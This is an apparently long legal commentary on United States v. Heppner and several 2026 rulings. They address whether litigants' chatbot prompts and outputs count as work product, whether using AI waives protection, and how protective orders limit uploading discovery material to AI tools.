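Rakoff reads Rule 16 correctly. The rule limits what a defendant must hand over on request, but it does not bar prosecutors from reading papers they already hold lawfully. A search also has a safeguard that a discovery request lacks, because a judge must first find probable cause. Still, the result is uncomfortable for defendants, because whether prosecutors may read a man's notes on his own defense can depend on whether agents found them before his lawyers had to answer a discovery request.

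The warrant also does not fully answer the work-product claim. If the agents had taken a trial outline by O'Neil from Heppner's desk, prosecutors presumably could not have read it merely because they had seized it rather than requested it. The doctrine the Supreme Court recognized in *Hickman* and *Nobles* is wider than the discovery rules, and Rakoff considered it separately from Rule 16. Rule 16 could still have helped Heppner show what the doctrine covers. If the rule partly codifies the doctrine, as Raggi wrote, its inclusion of the defendant's own documents is some reason to think the doctrine protects them too. This is not conclusive, since the drafters may have chosen to protect more in discovery than the doctrine does elsewhere.

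### A chronology written between lawyers

A trial judge had considered both rules this way in the case that became the Second Circuit's *Doe v. United States* (2009). Doe, the target of a grand jury investigation, wrote a chronology of his business dealings with a foreign country. He was between lawyers at the time because his previous one had been disqualified. The grand jury subpoenaed the chronology.

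After reviewing the civil and criminal rules and the case law, the trial judge concluded that the chronology was work product even though Doe had not necessarily produced it at the behest of counsel. The Second Circuit called this analysis "appropriate." Doe still lost, partly because he had shown the chronology to his assistant, who knew the facts firsthand, had her own lawyer and had conflicting interests in the case. The government had also shown a substantial need for it.

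McGuireWoods' *Second Circuit Notes Three Basic Work Product Principles in a Seven-Paragraph Opinion* concludes from *Doe* that clients can create work product without any lawyer's involvement. *Doe* is the strongest authority for Heppner, and Rakoff does not cite it. Like *Bice*, however, it is a summary order that does not bind later courts. The judges also did not need to decide whether the chronology was protected, since Doe would have lost either way.

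One could distinguish *Doe* because a man without a lawyer is acting as his own, whereas Heppner had Quinn Emanuel. Judges have used similar reasoning to protect pro se litigants (people who represent themselves), as in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. But under this distinction, a client who hires a lawyer loses protection for notes he could have kept private without one, and it is hard to see what purpose that serves.

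### Criticism and the best defense

Specialists disagree about whether this holding was controversial. Kemp counts it among the uncontroversial parts of the ruling. Curl and Kshirsagar call it a sound application of existing law, though they object strongly to what Rakoff wrote about confidentiality.

The law firm McGuireWoods, which publishes regular commentary on privilege, found the work product ruling more surprising than the denial of attorney-client privilege. Its *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) quotes the words in the civil rule that cover documents prepared by a party and calls them "about as clear as a rule can be." The firm had made the same complaint years earlier in *Court Refreshingly Interprets the Work Product Rule as it is Written*, which called some federal courts' insistence that a lawyer direct the work one of the doctrine's greatest mysteries.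 It praised a 2015 Oregon decision, *Nichol v. City of Springfield*, which held that even a plaintiff's friend could create work product.

This criticism is convincing for civil cases but weaker against *Heppner*, where the civil rule did not apply. McGuireWoods does not explain why a criminal court should have used that rule.

The best defense of the holding is that Rakoff had little choice. Langan and colleagues point out that the Second Circuit stated the behest standard in 2003 and repeated it in 2007, and that trial judges must follow the appeals court above them. To rule for Heppner, Rakoff would have had to depart from a 23-year-old rule or explain why it didn't apply. They also reject McCormack and Klapper's charge that he invented a limit by tying the doctrine to lawyers' mental processes, since Raggi had already described its purpose that way.

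Langan and colleagues are right that Judge Rakoff did not invent the behest requirement, but they overstate how far precedent bound him. A trial judge has to follow what an appeals court decided, and Raggi's court decided a dispute about bank records. They also quote her as writing that the doctrine is "now codified in Rule 16(b)(2)." She wrote that it is codified "in part," and named the civil rule first, because she was describing the same doctrine for civil and criminal cases. If the behest requirement binds trial judges as a complete definition, it binds them in civil cases too, where it contradicts the civil rule she cited.

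Rakoff probably could have ruled either way. Neither he nor his critics cite a binding Second Circuit decision that protects what a represented client writes on his own initiative, or one that clearly denies protection. The Second Circuit's wording supports his ruling, as does the principle that judges should read such protections narrowly. Heppner's position is supported by the text of two rules and a nonbinding order.

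### Prompts that lawyers write

Courts have been much more protective when a lawyer types the prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), lawyers for authors suing OpenAI over copyright had questioned ChatGPT while preparing their case, and OpenAI wanted to see the prompts. According to the law firm Covington, the federal court in Northern California held that the prompts contained "counsel's mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate" the tool. The judge therefore treated them as opinion work product, which has nearly absolute protection, and rejected OpenAI's argument that they were at most fact work product, which an opponent can obtain by showing substantial need.

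In May 2025, another judge in the same district agreed in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by music publishers. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) notes that this ruling protected both the prompts lawyers wrote to investigate the case and the answers they received. In August 2025, an order in the same suit allowed discovery of prompts by employees outside the legal department. Covington takes this as a sign that courts give non-lawyers less protection. But why a prompt was written matters at least as much as who wrote it. An employee who uses a chatbot for routine work has no work-product claim even under Moses's reading, because he is not preparing for litigation.

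*Tremblay* is consistent with *Heppner* because choosing what to ask a chatbot about a case takes legal judgment, and Rakoff thinks the work product doctrine protects a lawyer's legal judgment. Under the two decisions, the same words typed into the same service can be almost fully protected from discovery or fully discoverable, depending on who typed them.

McCormack and Klapper argue that this gives the government an unfair advantage. As eDiscovery Today summarizes their argument, prosecutors can prepare cases using AI with work-product protection, while a defendant who does the same creates a "timestamped, verbatim record" that prosecutors can read. The comparison is a little misleading, because a defense lawyer's prompts should get the same protection as a prosecutor's. The disadvantage falls on clients who do the work themselves, and those who cannot afford many hours of a lawyer's time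 have the most reason to do so.

### Heppner's reports under each rule

The table applies each approach to the reports as Heppner's lawyers described them. It does not cover whether he gave up any protection by using Claude.

| Approach | Who must have prepared the document | Result for Heppner's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rakoff's reading of the doctrine | A lawyer, or someone a lawyer asked | No protection |
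| Civil rule, as in *Shih* | A party, a representative, or someone working for either | Protection, unless the opponent shows substantial need |
| Trial judge's approach in *Doe* | The client, even without a lawyer's request | Protection, unless the government shows substantial need |
| Criminal discovery rule | The defendant, his attorney or his agent | Prosecutors cannot demand them in discovery, but may read them after a lawful seizure |
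| *Tremblay* | A lawyer | Nearly absolute protection if his lawyers had written the prompts, but nothing for his own |

Under the civil rule or the approach in *Doe*, the next question would have been whether prosecutors needed the reports. The government succeeded in *Doe* partly because it could not interview the target and his assistant did not know some of the facts. Prosecutors could not make Heppner testify either, so they might have had a good claim to anything he told Claude about his own conduct that no witness or company record could supply. Their claim to his legal arguments would have been much weaker, because the exception for need is not meant to give one side access to the other's legal theories.

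It is less certain that those arguments would have counted as opinion work product. When a judge orders disclosure under the civil rule, she must still protect the mental impressions and legal theories of "a party's attorney or other representative." That phrase doesn't mention the party himself, although the rule's definition of protected material does. A judge applying the rule to Heppner would probably have had to read the thirty-one documents privately and separate the facts from the arguments. She might then have given prosecutors his account of a payment and withheld the defense he built on it.

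## Whether using an AI service gives up work-product protection

A client whose own notes count as work product can still lose the protection by showing them to the wrong person. Typing notes into a chatbot gives them to the company that runs it. Whether this ends the protection depends on the test for waiver, and work-product protection is harder to waive than the attorney-client privilege.

A client usually waives attorney-client privilege by voluntarily telling an outsider what he and his lawyer discussed, but he waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a case in the federal district court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti applied the work-product test to ChatGPT. He took the test partly from *United States v. AT&T* (1980), where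 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said that disclosure to a third person "should not suffice in itself for waiver of the work product privilege."

The tests differ because the two protections have different purposes. Attorney-client privilege protects confidentiality, which a client gives up by repeating a privileged conversation to others. Work-product protection keeps a litigant's preparation from her opponent, who gains nothing when she shows her notes to a friend.

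Suppose a restaurant owner is suing a builder over a collapsed ceiling. She shows her brother a letter of advice from her lawyer and her own notes on the weak points of her case. The letter has probably lost its privilege because her brother is an outsider. Her notes are still work product in any court that protects a party's own preparation, because he is unlikely to give them to the builder. If he were the builder's business partner, she might lose both protections. Doe, the grand jury target who wrote a chronology while he was between lawyers, lost partly because he had shown it to an assistant whose interests conflicted with his.

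Judge Rakoff thought that giving information to Anthropic was like giving it to any other third party, which is enough to waive attorney-client privilege. But it is not enough to waive work-product protection, because Anthropic was not Heppner's adversary in the case.

Rakoff did not apply the test for waiver of work-product protection, since he had already found that the AI Documents were not work product. If he had, prosecutors would have had a better argument than most opponents do, because Heppner's adversary was the government and Anthropic's policy allowed it to give users' data to regulators. But the test concerns what is likely to happen, not merely what a company's terms permit, and Rakoff cites no evidence that Anthropic volunteers users' defense notes to prosecutors.

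A lawsuit against the AI company itself would be a harder case, because the user would be typing her arguments into her adversary's product. In *Tremblay*, lawyers for authors who were suing OpenAI questioned ChatGPT, and the judge still treated their prompts as opinion work product.

### Litigants without lawyers

Patti issued his order in *Warner* on February 10, 2026, the same day Rakoff announced his ruling in *Heppner*. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco and a related company in an employment case and had represented herself since her lawyers withdrew. The companies demanded "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the lawsuit. They argued that she had waived any protection by using ChatGPT.

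Patti gave several reasons for refusing. The companies had filed their motion on December 23, after the December 5 discovery deadline. The information they sought was irrelevant, or mattered too little to justify the demand. The civil rule protects what a party prepares for litigation, and a pro se litigant can claim that protection. Warner had not waived that protection, because ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons," even though people may run them out of the user's sight.

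In this last remark, Patti takes a side in the dispute over whether a chatbot is a third party, but he did not need to. Under the test he had just stated, Warner could have shared her notes with many people without waiving protection, as long as none of them was likely to tell Gilbarco. He also didn't need to decide waiver, since the motion was late. His order is therefore weaker authority on waiver than some summaries suggest. McGuireWoods points out that he did not address attorney-client privilege.

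More persuasively, he agreed with Warner that the companies' theory "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment," and noted that they had supported it with a news article instead of a case. Warner had asked for two internal investigation reports that the companies were withholding. Patti reviewed these in camera and found that they were both privileged and work product. He concluded that each side wanted to see the other's thinking while hiding its own. He ordered neither to produce such material, and did not even make Warner list her AI material in a privilege log.

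In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Archie Morgan, who also represents himself, alleges that his former employer subjected him to a hostile workplace and fired him because of his race and national origin. On March 30, 2026, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado ruled that the civil work-product rule can cover his use of AI to prepare his case. She found nothing in the rule's text that requires a lawyer's involvement. Other courts had already protected the diaries and notebooks of people without lawyers, and she reasoned that pro se litigants should get the same protection as everyone else because they have to meet the same standards.

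She discussed waiver more fully than Patti did. She accepted that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic collect what people type, but noted that Google stores millions of people's email and that Gmail users do not give up all confidentiality. She cited the U.S. Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter*, which held that people can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in information that a company holds about them, though she acknowledged that the case concerned government searches, not work product. She argued that users have an even stronger claim to privacy in chatbot conversations than in email, because chatbots invite people to confide in them. She also thought a chat was very unlikely to reach an adversary "absent some legal process to compel it."

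The argument about confiding is the weakest of these. Dominguez Braswell cites research showing that people tell chatbots sensitive things, often without understanding what happens to the information. This research shows that people trust chatbots, but not that their trust is reasonable. Her point about adversaries is enough by itself, though it needs the exception for legal process because an opponent can always ask a court for a subpoena. If that possibility counted as a likely disclosure, nothing a litigant stored with an outside company could be work product.

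However, V2X had asked for the name of Morgan's AI tool and new language in the protective order, not for his prompts. Most of what Dominguez Braswell wrote about prompts and replies therefore went beyond what the dispute required, though it has been influential. A federal court in New Mexico adopted her reasoning on April 22 in *Tym v. Cerno*, according to Charlotin. The defendants, who included the state's Health Care Authority, wanted to know what a pro se plaintiff had asked tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. The court held that the work-product doctrine might protect those exchanges if the plaintiff had used AI to prepare filings or get ready for hearings.

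### Texas and New York

Two state courts ruled for AI users in the first week of June. In *Tate v. Legacy*, a lawsuit over a car dealership buyout, the plaintiff company withheld the ChatGPT conversations of its executive Kris Tate, who is not a lawyer. According to Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court*, the defendants sought the conversations by arguing that the work-product doctrine does not cover a non-lawyer's AI chats and that, even if it did, Tate had waived the protection by sharing information with ChatGPT.

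Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats in camera and rejected both arguments on June 3 in a minute entry, a brief note in the court's record (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product* (Martínez, 2026) reports that he protected only some of the conversations.

*Tate* is closer to *Heppner* than the earlier rulings are. Tate's company presumably had a lawyer, since companies generally have to appear in court through one, and the defendants' first argument makes sense only if the chats were Tate's work and not the lawyer's. But Tate was an executive of a party in a civil case, and the Texas work-product rule, like the federal one, covers what a party prepares. The Texas Lawbook illustrates the risk with a business owner who uses AI to write an account of an accident and prints it for a meeting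 with a lawyer the next morning. Six months later someone sues, and the account helps the other side. Under Dorfman's approach, the owner would have to show that she wrote it because she expected a lawsuit.

In a New York case, the opponents of John Recchio, a defendant representing himself, subpoenaed the AI company whose service he had used. The subpoenas demanded everything he had typed, uploaded or received in preparing his court papers and other communications, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026). Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York* identifies the company as OpenAI. Justice Rhonda Fischer of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, a trial court despite its name, quashed the subpoenas on June 4 in *Assini v Hayward* (2026). She held that AI-assisted drafting can qualify as protected preparation for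 litigation and that using AI does not waive the protection.

*Assini* matters to the waiver test because an adversary's most obvious way to get a chat is to subpoena the provider. If courts quash such subpoenas, an adversary is even less likely to get the chats. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since chats stay out of an adversary's reach partly because courts protect them. But the same is true of papers in a rented storage unit, and nobody thinks a litigant waives protection by renting one.

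Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) compares a litigant's AI log to a legal pad full of notes on strategy. The comparison fits Recchio, who had no lawyer and apparently did his drafting with AI. It fits less well for someone who also uses the account to plan holidays and write birthday messages, because much of that log has nothing to do with litigation.

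### A girlfriend's documents in Massachusetts

A ruling later that month reached the opposite result. Earl Shealy was disputing a $2 million promissory note connected with the sale of a Boston gas station. He emailed the loan documents and a letter alleging default to his girlfriend, Debbi Fields. She put them into ChatGPT and sent him a draft reply and other documents, which the defendants later demanded. Shealy had a lawyer, but the lawyer was not involved in this. Fields testified that she had been "like a Xerox," according to Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026).

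On June 16, Judge Debra Squires-Lee ordered Shealy to produce the documents. She said *Warner* and *Morgan* concerned people without lawyers, whereas Shealy had "sophisticated, capable counsel," so his case was more like *Heppner*. She held that neither a romantic partner's questions to an AI program nor the program's answers are work product unless a lawyer directed the work.

Squires-Lee reasoned that Fields was not Shealy's "representative" because she had no substantive connection to the case or to his lawyers. That seems right. But the Massachusetts rule also covers documents prepared "by or for another party," which on an ordinary reading would include the documents Fields made for Shealy. Squires-Lee worried that protecting the work of friends and partners would expand the doctrine without limit, though the requirement that documents be prepared in anticipation of litigation already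 limits it considerably.

She also held that ChatGPT's replies could not be opinion work product because "AI is a tool, not a person," and a tool has no mental impressions to reveal. Patti had used nearly the same words to rule for Warner, reasoning that nobody discloses a secret by typing it into a tool. Both points can be true, but she overlooked how much of the user's thinking a reply can contain. If a litigant asks ChatGPT to strengthen an argument that a contract was void, the answer will reveal that argument. In *Concord*, the music publishers' case against Anthropic, a judge protected the answers that lawyers received as well as their prompts.

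The holding covers a partner's use of AI. Nixon Peabody notes that Squires-Lee indicated, but did not hold, that a client's own chats would also lack protection if no lawyer had directed them.

### Proof for each document

A litigant who wins on waiver still has to show that the particular chats are work product. A federal magistrate judge in Florida made this clear on October 21 in *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*. The Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach is suing Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, for defamation, and wanted his AI chats about the hotel and its staff. The judge thought the chats could show whether he meant to harm the hotel, which is relevant to punitive damages, according to Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats*.

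Boteach wanted to withhold all his communications with AI platforms. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) quotes the judge's answer that using AI "does not automatically establish either discoverability or protection." The civil rule can protect material that a party prepares on an AI platform, even if no lawyer asked for it. But Boteach would have to claim protection for each document separately, with evidence that he had prepared it in anticipation of litigation.

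This is how courts have long treated paper documents, and it suits chatbots particularly well because people use them for so many things. Suppose a chef sues a food critic for defamation, and the critic has three chats about the chef on the same evening:

- He asks for possible defenses to the lawsuit. This is preparation for litigation, so he has a good claim.
- He asks for help with another hostile review. He has almost no claim, even though the lawsuit is already under way.
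- He pastes in the new review and asks whether the chef could sue him over it as well. This is harder, because he is expecting litigation but also deciding what to publish. The Second Circuit's 1998 *Adlman* decision gives him some support.

A blanket rule would give the wrong result for at least one of these chats. To decide which are protected, a judge needs to know when each chat took place, what the critic was preparing at the time and whether he used the result. A sworn statement may be enough for the first chat. For the third, the judge may have to read it in camera, as Dorfman did with Tate's conversations. This takes time, and one person can easily have hundreds of chats. Courts have not settled how specific the evidence must be, or whether a long conversation that moves from legal defenses to publicity counts as one document or several.

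### Where the rulings really conflict with *Heppner*

| Case | Who used AI | Kind of case | Did using AI waive work product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Defendant with lawyers | Criminal | Not decided, since the court found no work product |
| *Warner* | Pro se plaintiff | Civil | No |
| *Morgan* | Pro se plaintiff | Civil | Not automatically |
| *Tym* | Pro se plaintiff | Civil | Not automatically |
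| *Tate* | Plaintiff company's executive | Civil | No |
| *Assini* | Pro se defendant | Civil | No |
| *Shealy* | Girlfriend of a plaintiff with a lawyer | Civil | Not decided, since the court found no work product |
| *Fontainebleau* | Defendant | Civil | Not automatically, but he must prove his claim for each document |

Rakoff never decided whether Heppner had waived work-product protection. Every court in the table that considered the question ruled that using an AI service is not in itself a waiver. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes an emerging split over whether people waive the protection by using public AI tools, with *Heppner* on one side and the Michigan and Colorado rulings on the other.

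None of these rulings holds that attorney-client privilege covers chats with a consumer AI service, so Rakoff's main holding is consistent with all of them. The pro se litigants could hardly have claimed the privilege, since they had no attorney.

Most of the remaining differences come from the facts. In *Warner*, *Morgan*, *Tym* and *Assini*, the person using AI had no lawyer. The Boston litigator Kurt Fliegauf says in Berkman (2026), *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend*, that this matters because a pro se litigant may need AI to develop legal theories, while a client with a lawyer does not. This may be true of Heppner, who was represented by Quinn Emanuel, but it is less convincing for a client who can afford only a few hours of a lawyer's time.

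The rulings after *Heppner* also all came in civil cases. Dominguez Braswell's first reason for not following Rakoff was that the civil rule, which protects a party's own work, did not apply to his case. None of these decisions establishes that a criminal defendant with a lawyer can protect his AI chats.

But the courts do disagree about whether a lawyer must have asked for the work. Rakoff and Squires-Lee say yes, and the Florida and Texas courts say no. Suppose GWG's bondholders had sued Heppner and demanded the thirty-one AI Documents in discovery. A judge who followed *Tate* or *Fontainebleau* would review each one and probably protect those that outlined his defenses to the lawsuit. A judge who followed Squires-Lee's reasoning would order him to produce them all. The lawyer Colin Zick, whom Berkman also quotes, supports the second result because he thinks the doctrine exists to shield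 "the work of legal advocates." That describes its origins well but leaves out the 1970 amendment, which extended the civil rule to parties.

Dominguez Braswell and Rakoff also disagree about privacy. She thinks it is "entirely reasonable" to expect some confidentiality from a chatbot, even when the user knows a company is storing the conversation. He thinks Heppner could have no such expectation, given Anthropic's terms. The two rulings are compatible because hers is about work product, which doesn't depend on confidentiality in the same way. But clients who later claim attorney-client privilege for AI chats will almost certainly quote her.

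### What opponents can still obtain

Morgan tried to withhold even the name of his AI tool, arguing that a litigant's choice of software reveals his strategy. Dominguez Braswell could not see how, and Morgan had the burden of showing it. She gave him ten days to name every AI platform he had used with information that V2X had designated confidential. V2X had a legitimate reason to ask, since it appeared that Morgan had already submitted some of this information to an AI system.

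Dorfman required more in *Tate*. According to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026), he ordered Tate to identify every discovery document he had put into ChatGPT, including those covered by a protective order. Such a list can reveal more about strategy than the name of a tool does, because it shows which documents Tate thought important. Courts sometimes protect a lawyer's selection of documents for this reason, as in *Sporck v. Peil*, a 1985 decision that Dominguez Braswell mentioned but did not need to apply. The defendants need to know where their confidential documents went, but that does not justify making Tate list the others.

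Work-product protection also doesn't prevent the other side from learning the facts. When Warner complained that she could not see the companies' investigation reports, Patti replied that she had the names of everyone the investigators had interviewed and could have questioned them under oath. Gilbarco could likewise ask Warner what happened at work, even if she had discussed it with ChatGPT.

A litigant cannot use AI to answer such questions, though. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, another Michigan case, a pro se plaintiff had ChatGPT open during her deposition in January 2026. She refused to say whether she was typing into it and cited attorney-client privilege, although she had no attorney. The court ordered her not to use AI to help her answer, according to Charlotin, and eventually dismissed her case because she repeatedly failed to comply with discovery.

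Expert witnesses have less protection because the other side can examine how they reached their opinions. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a Connecticut magistrate judge ordered the foundation in May 2026 to disclose the prompts its expert's team had used to select documents, and a district judge upheld the order in November, as Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports.

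### Protective orders that restrict AI

Litigants also upload documents they receive from their opponents in discovery to chatbots, and a protective order may restrict this. Patti found no evidence that Warner had uploaded any of the companies' confidential documents. In *Morgan*, where a litigant had apparently done this, Dominguez Braswell added a clause on AI to the protective order.

Neither side's draft satisfied her. Morgan wanted to allow AI tools that operate in a "secure, closed-circuit environment," which she thought dealt with hackers more than with companies that collect data. V2X's version seemed to her to fit the exact terms of its own contracts with AI providers. Under the clause she wrote, nobody may put confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract meets these conditions:

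- the provider may not store or use the information to train or improve its model;
- the provider may not disclose it to anyone else, except where this is essential to running the service and the recipient accepts equally strict duties;
- the user can have all of it deleted on request.

The user must also keep written documentation of these terms.

Holding that chats with mainstream AI services can keep their work-product protection is consistent with forbidding the parties to put confidential information into the same services. The waiver test lets a litigant take some risk with her own notes, as long as her adversary is unlikely to see them, but she has no right to take that risk with someone else's medical records or trade secrets.

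Dominguez Braswell admitted that her clause would rule out most free and cheap AI tools and put pro se litigants at a disadvantage. The accounts that meet her conditions may be expensive or available only to organizations. She therefore warned both sides against marking too much as confidential. A company that marks every page confidential can stop an opponent without a lawyer from using AI on any of it, while its own law firm keeps using a business account.

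A federal court in Kansas went further on March 25 in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, where the AI users were lawyers. The defendants asked the court to keep all discovery material, confidential or not, out of public AI tools. They argued that these tools continually train on what people submit, so nobody could retrieve a document handed over by mistake. They also cited European privacy law and the danger of exposing critical infrastructure. The plaintiffs objected that the ban was burdensome and violated the First Amendment. According to Charlotin, the court sided with the defendants but allowed closed AI tools. The training argument is too broad, since many services let users turn training off, but it does apply to some accounts.

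Another Kansas case shows how hard these clauses are to apply to AI agents. Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb is suing over a trademark, represents himself and used ChatGPT to help draft "pretty much every document" in the case. His protective order required anyone who "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool to first certify certain safeguards in writing, including deleting the material when the case ends and keeping it from unauthorized people. Tillman didn't certify any safeguards. He kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and let Codex, an OpenAI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, open them there. He told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded," according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026).

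Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on December 2 that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. Tillman had conceded that the program reviewed an expert's report. She permanently barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move the files to where his AI tools couldn't access them. She also ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its request for sanctions. But she refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with it. Either side can still object to the district judge.

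Her reading makes sense for an agent whose model runs on a company's servers, because the agent has to send text there to analyze it. Tillman also exposed a problem with the clause itself when he said he could delete his own files but could not certify what happened to copies in the provider's backup systems. Few users could, so a strict judge might find that even a careful litigant with a business account could not make the promise.

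Robinson describes a ruling about the wording of one protective order, not about waiver. But if other courts treat an agent's access the same way when they decide claims of attorney-client privilege, a client could disclose her lawyer's letters merely by leaving them in a folder that the agent opens. Her own notes in the same folder would be safer, because they would keep work-product protection unless the AI company was her adversary or was likely to pass them to one.

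## The ruling's effect on Heppner's trial and on other courts

Heppner's trial opened on April 21, 2026, ten weeks after Rakoff ruled on the AI Documents. Rakoff decided only that neither protection kept the documents from "Government inspection." Some accounts of the ruling suggest that it let prosecutors show the documents to the jury, but a judge would still have had to admit them as evidence, and someone would have had to present them.

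Prosecutors already had Heppner's thirty-one documents and asked only for a ruling that they were unprotected. McDermott's *Lessons from United States v. Heppner* incorrectly says that the government moved to compel "production and use of those materials at trial." Carpenter (2026), in *Executive with Kansas political ties guilty of fraud in $150M scheme*, wrote that the ruling prevented Heppner from using the privilege to "shield from the jury" the documents. When the trial opened, a newsletter by Sherman Smith, editor of the same news outlet, had said more accurately that Heppner could not shield them from prosecutors.

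Carpenter's version is partly right, because a valid privilege would also have kept the documents out of the trial. The ruling removed that obstacle, but prosecutors still had to satisfy the rules of evidence.

### Whether the jury could see the documents

Evidence must be relevant, and a judge can exclude even relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The hearsay rule probably would not have kept out Heppner's messages to Claude, since prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own statements against him. Claude's replies would have been harder to use as proof because they were not his words. Jurors might also have taken Heppner's research into his possible defenses as a sign of guilt, a kind of prejudice a judge might want to avoid.

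During the trial, Rakoff excluded other evidence that prosecutors were free to read. Jurors heard that Heppner had spent $59 million on his Dallas mansion, but Rakoff stopped prosecutors from asking witnesses about details such as the amount of marble in a bathroom, according to InvestmentNews' *Beneficient, GWG boss spent $59 million on home improvements*.

Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Heppner's lawyer, Benjamin O'Neil, warned at the February 10 hearing that using the AI Documents at trial could create a "witness-advocate conflict," because his own firm would become a witness. Rakoff called this "an interesting point" and told O'Neil, "you've put the government on notice." He suggested that making defense counsel a witness mid-trial would risk a mistrial, which would end the trial without a verdict and might mean starting again.

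The conflict arises because Heppner had typed in things his lawyers told him. Suppose one report said that a certain payment would look bad to a jury, and prosecutors presented this as Heppner's admission. The defense might answer that he was only repeating O'Neil's assessment. Heppner could testify to that, but he had a right not to testify. The other person who could confirm it was O'Neil, and professional rules generally prevent a lawyer from testifying on a disputed fact and arguing the case to the same jury, because jurors might not know whether to treat the lawyer's words as evidence or argument. If O'Neil had to withdraw, Heppner would lose his lawyer mid-trial.

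So the lawyers' contribution to the documents did little to support the privilege claim but gave prosecutors a good reason not to use them. Rakoff did not exclude the documents, though, and he left the point out of his written opinion.

It is unclear from public accounts whether the jury saw any of the AI Documents. *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarizes what the trial established. It describes the invented debt, the lies to GWG's board committee, the backdated paperwork and the doctored minutes, but not the AI Documents. News reports describe similar evidence. InvestmentNews' *Beneficient, GWG chair used phony, backdated documents in scheme to defraud millions* (2026) reports that a childhood friend and distant cousin of Heppner's testified that he had signed false documents dated months before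 he started working for Heppner. These accounts don't prove that prosecutors left the AI Documents out of the three-week trial, but the trial transcript and exhibit list would show whether they did.

Prosecutors may well have done without the AI documents. As O'Neil pointed out at the hearing, Heppner had not created them during the alleged scheme, so they were less direct evidence of fraud than the backdated paperwork. Prosecutors also had witnesses who could describe the false documents firsthand, so they had little reason to risk a mistrial.

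### The verdict and what followed

The defense told the jury that former insiders were making Heppner a scapegoat for GWG's collapse, according to Law360's *USA v. HEPPNER*. On May 7, the jury convicted him of four of the five charges in the indictment. Carpenter describes the verdict as guilty on all four counts, so the fifth charge, falsifying corporate records, was apparently no longer in the case when the jury decided.

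Rakoff set sentencing for October 7, then moved it to October 21. About a week before the new date, he allowed Heppner to replace O'Neil and the rest of the Quinn Emanuel team, who cited a "complete breakdown in communications," as Kelly reports. Heppner hired Alexandra Shapiro and Jonathan Bach. On October 21, the court adjourned the sentencing without setting a new date, and none seems to have been reported by early December. Heppner reportedly plans to appeal.

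### How the ruling could reach the Second Circuit

A federal defendant generally must be sentenced before he can appeal his conviction, so the adjournment also delays any review of the privilege ruling. Appeals courts heard Kovel's and Fortenbaugh's claims earlier because both men refused to give up the information and trial judges held them in contempt. Heppner could not take that route because the FBI already had his documents.

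Once Rakoff enters the sentence, Heppner will have fourteen days to file a notice of appeal. He could challenge the privilege ruling along with anything else he thinks went wrong. The Second Circuit usually reviews privilege rulings for abuse of discretion, which by definition includes getting the law wrong. The appeals judges would therefore decide legal questions for themselves, such as whether a client can create work product without a lawyer's request. They would defer to Rakoff mainly on questions of fact, such as what Heppner intended when he used Claude.

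This gives Heppner's new lawyers some room on appeal, because the main facts are not in dispute. But that is largely because Quinn Emanuel conceded them, and the new lawyers can hardly argue now that the old ones directed the searches. They may also have trouble raising new arguments, because appeals courts often reject arguments that were not made at the time unless the error was plain. That could be a problem for the defense, since Rakoff ruled before it had filed an opposition brief.

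An appeals court might not decide whether Rakoff was wrong, even if the defense has a strong argument that he was. Under Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the court must disregard an error that did not affect the defendant's substantial rights, which for a ruling like this one generally means an error that did not influence the verdict. If the defendant objected in time, the government has to show that the error was harmless.

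If prosecutors never showed the jury an AI Document, the Second Circuit should be able to resolve this issue fairly easily, without deciding whether the documents were protected, because the conviction would stand either way. If prosecutors did, the judges would have to consider how much that document mattered beside the cousin's testimony, the backdated paperwork and the altered minutes.

The documents could also have helped prosecutors without appearing at trial, a possibility that is harder for both sides to address. If one of Heppner's reports had outlined the scapegoat defense, for example, prosecutors could have prepared their witnesses for it weeks before his lawyers presented it. That would be a real disadvantage for Heppner, close to what the justices feared in *Hickman*. But the transcript would show almost no sign of it, and prosecutors could answer that they had expected the defense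 anyway, since blaming colleagues is common in fraud cases.

The Second Circuit could also decide the appeal on another issue. At the February hearing, Rakoff said he was "particularly intrigued" by the argument that the charge of lying to auditors was brought too late, according to Law360. The jury went on to convict Heppner on that charge, so his new lawyers may well raise the argument again. If they won, the court would overturn that one conviction without affecting the privilege ruling.

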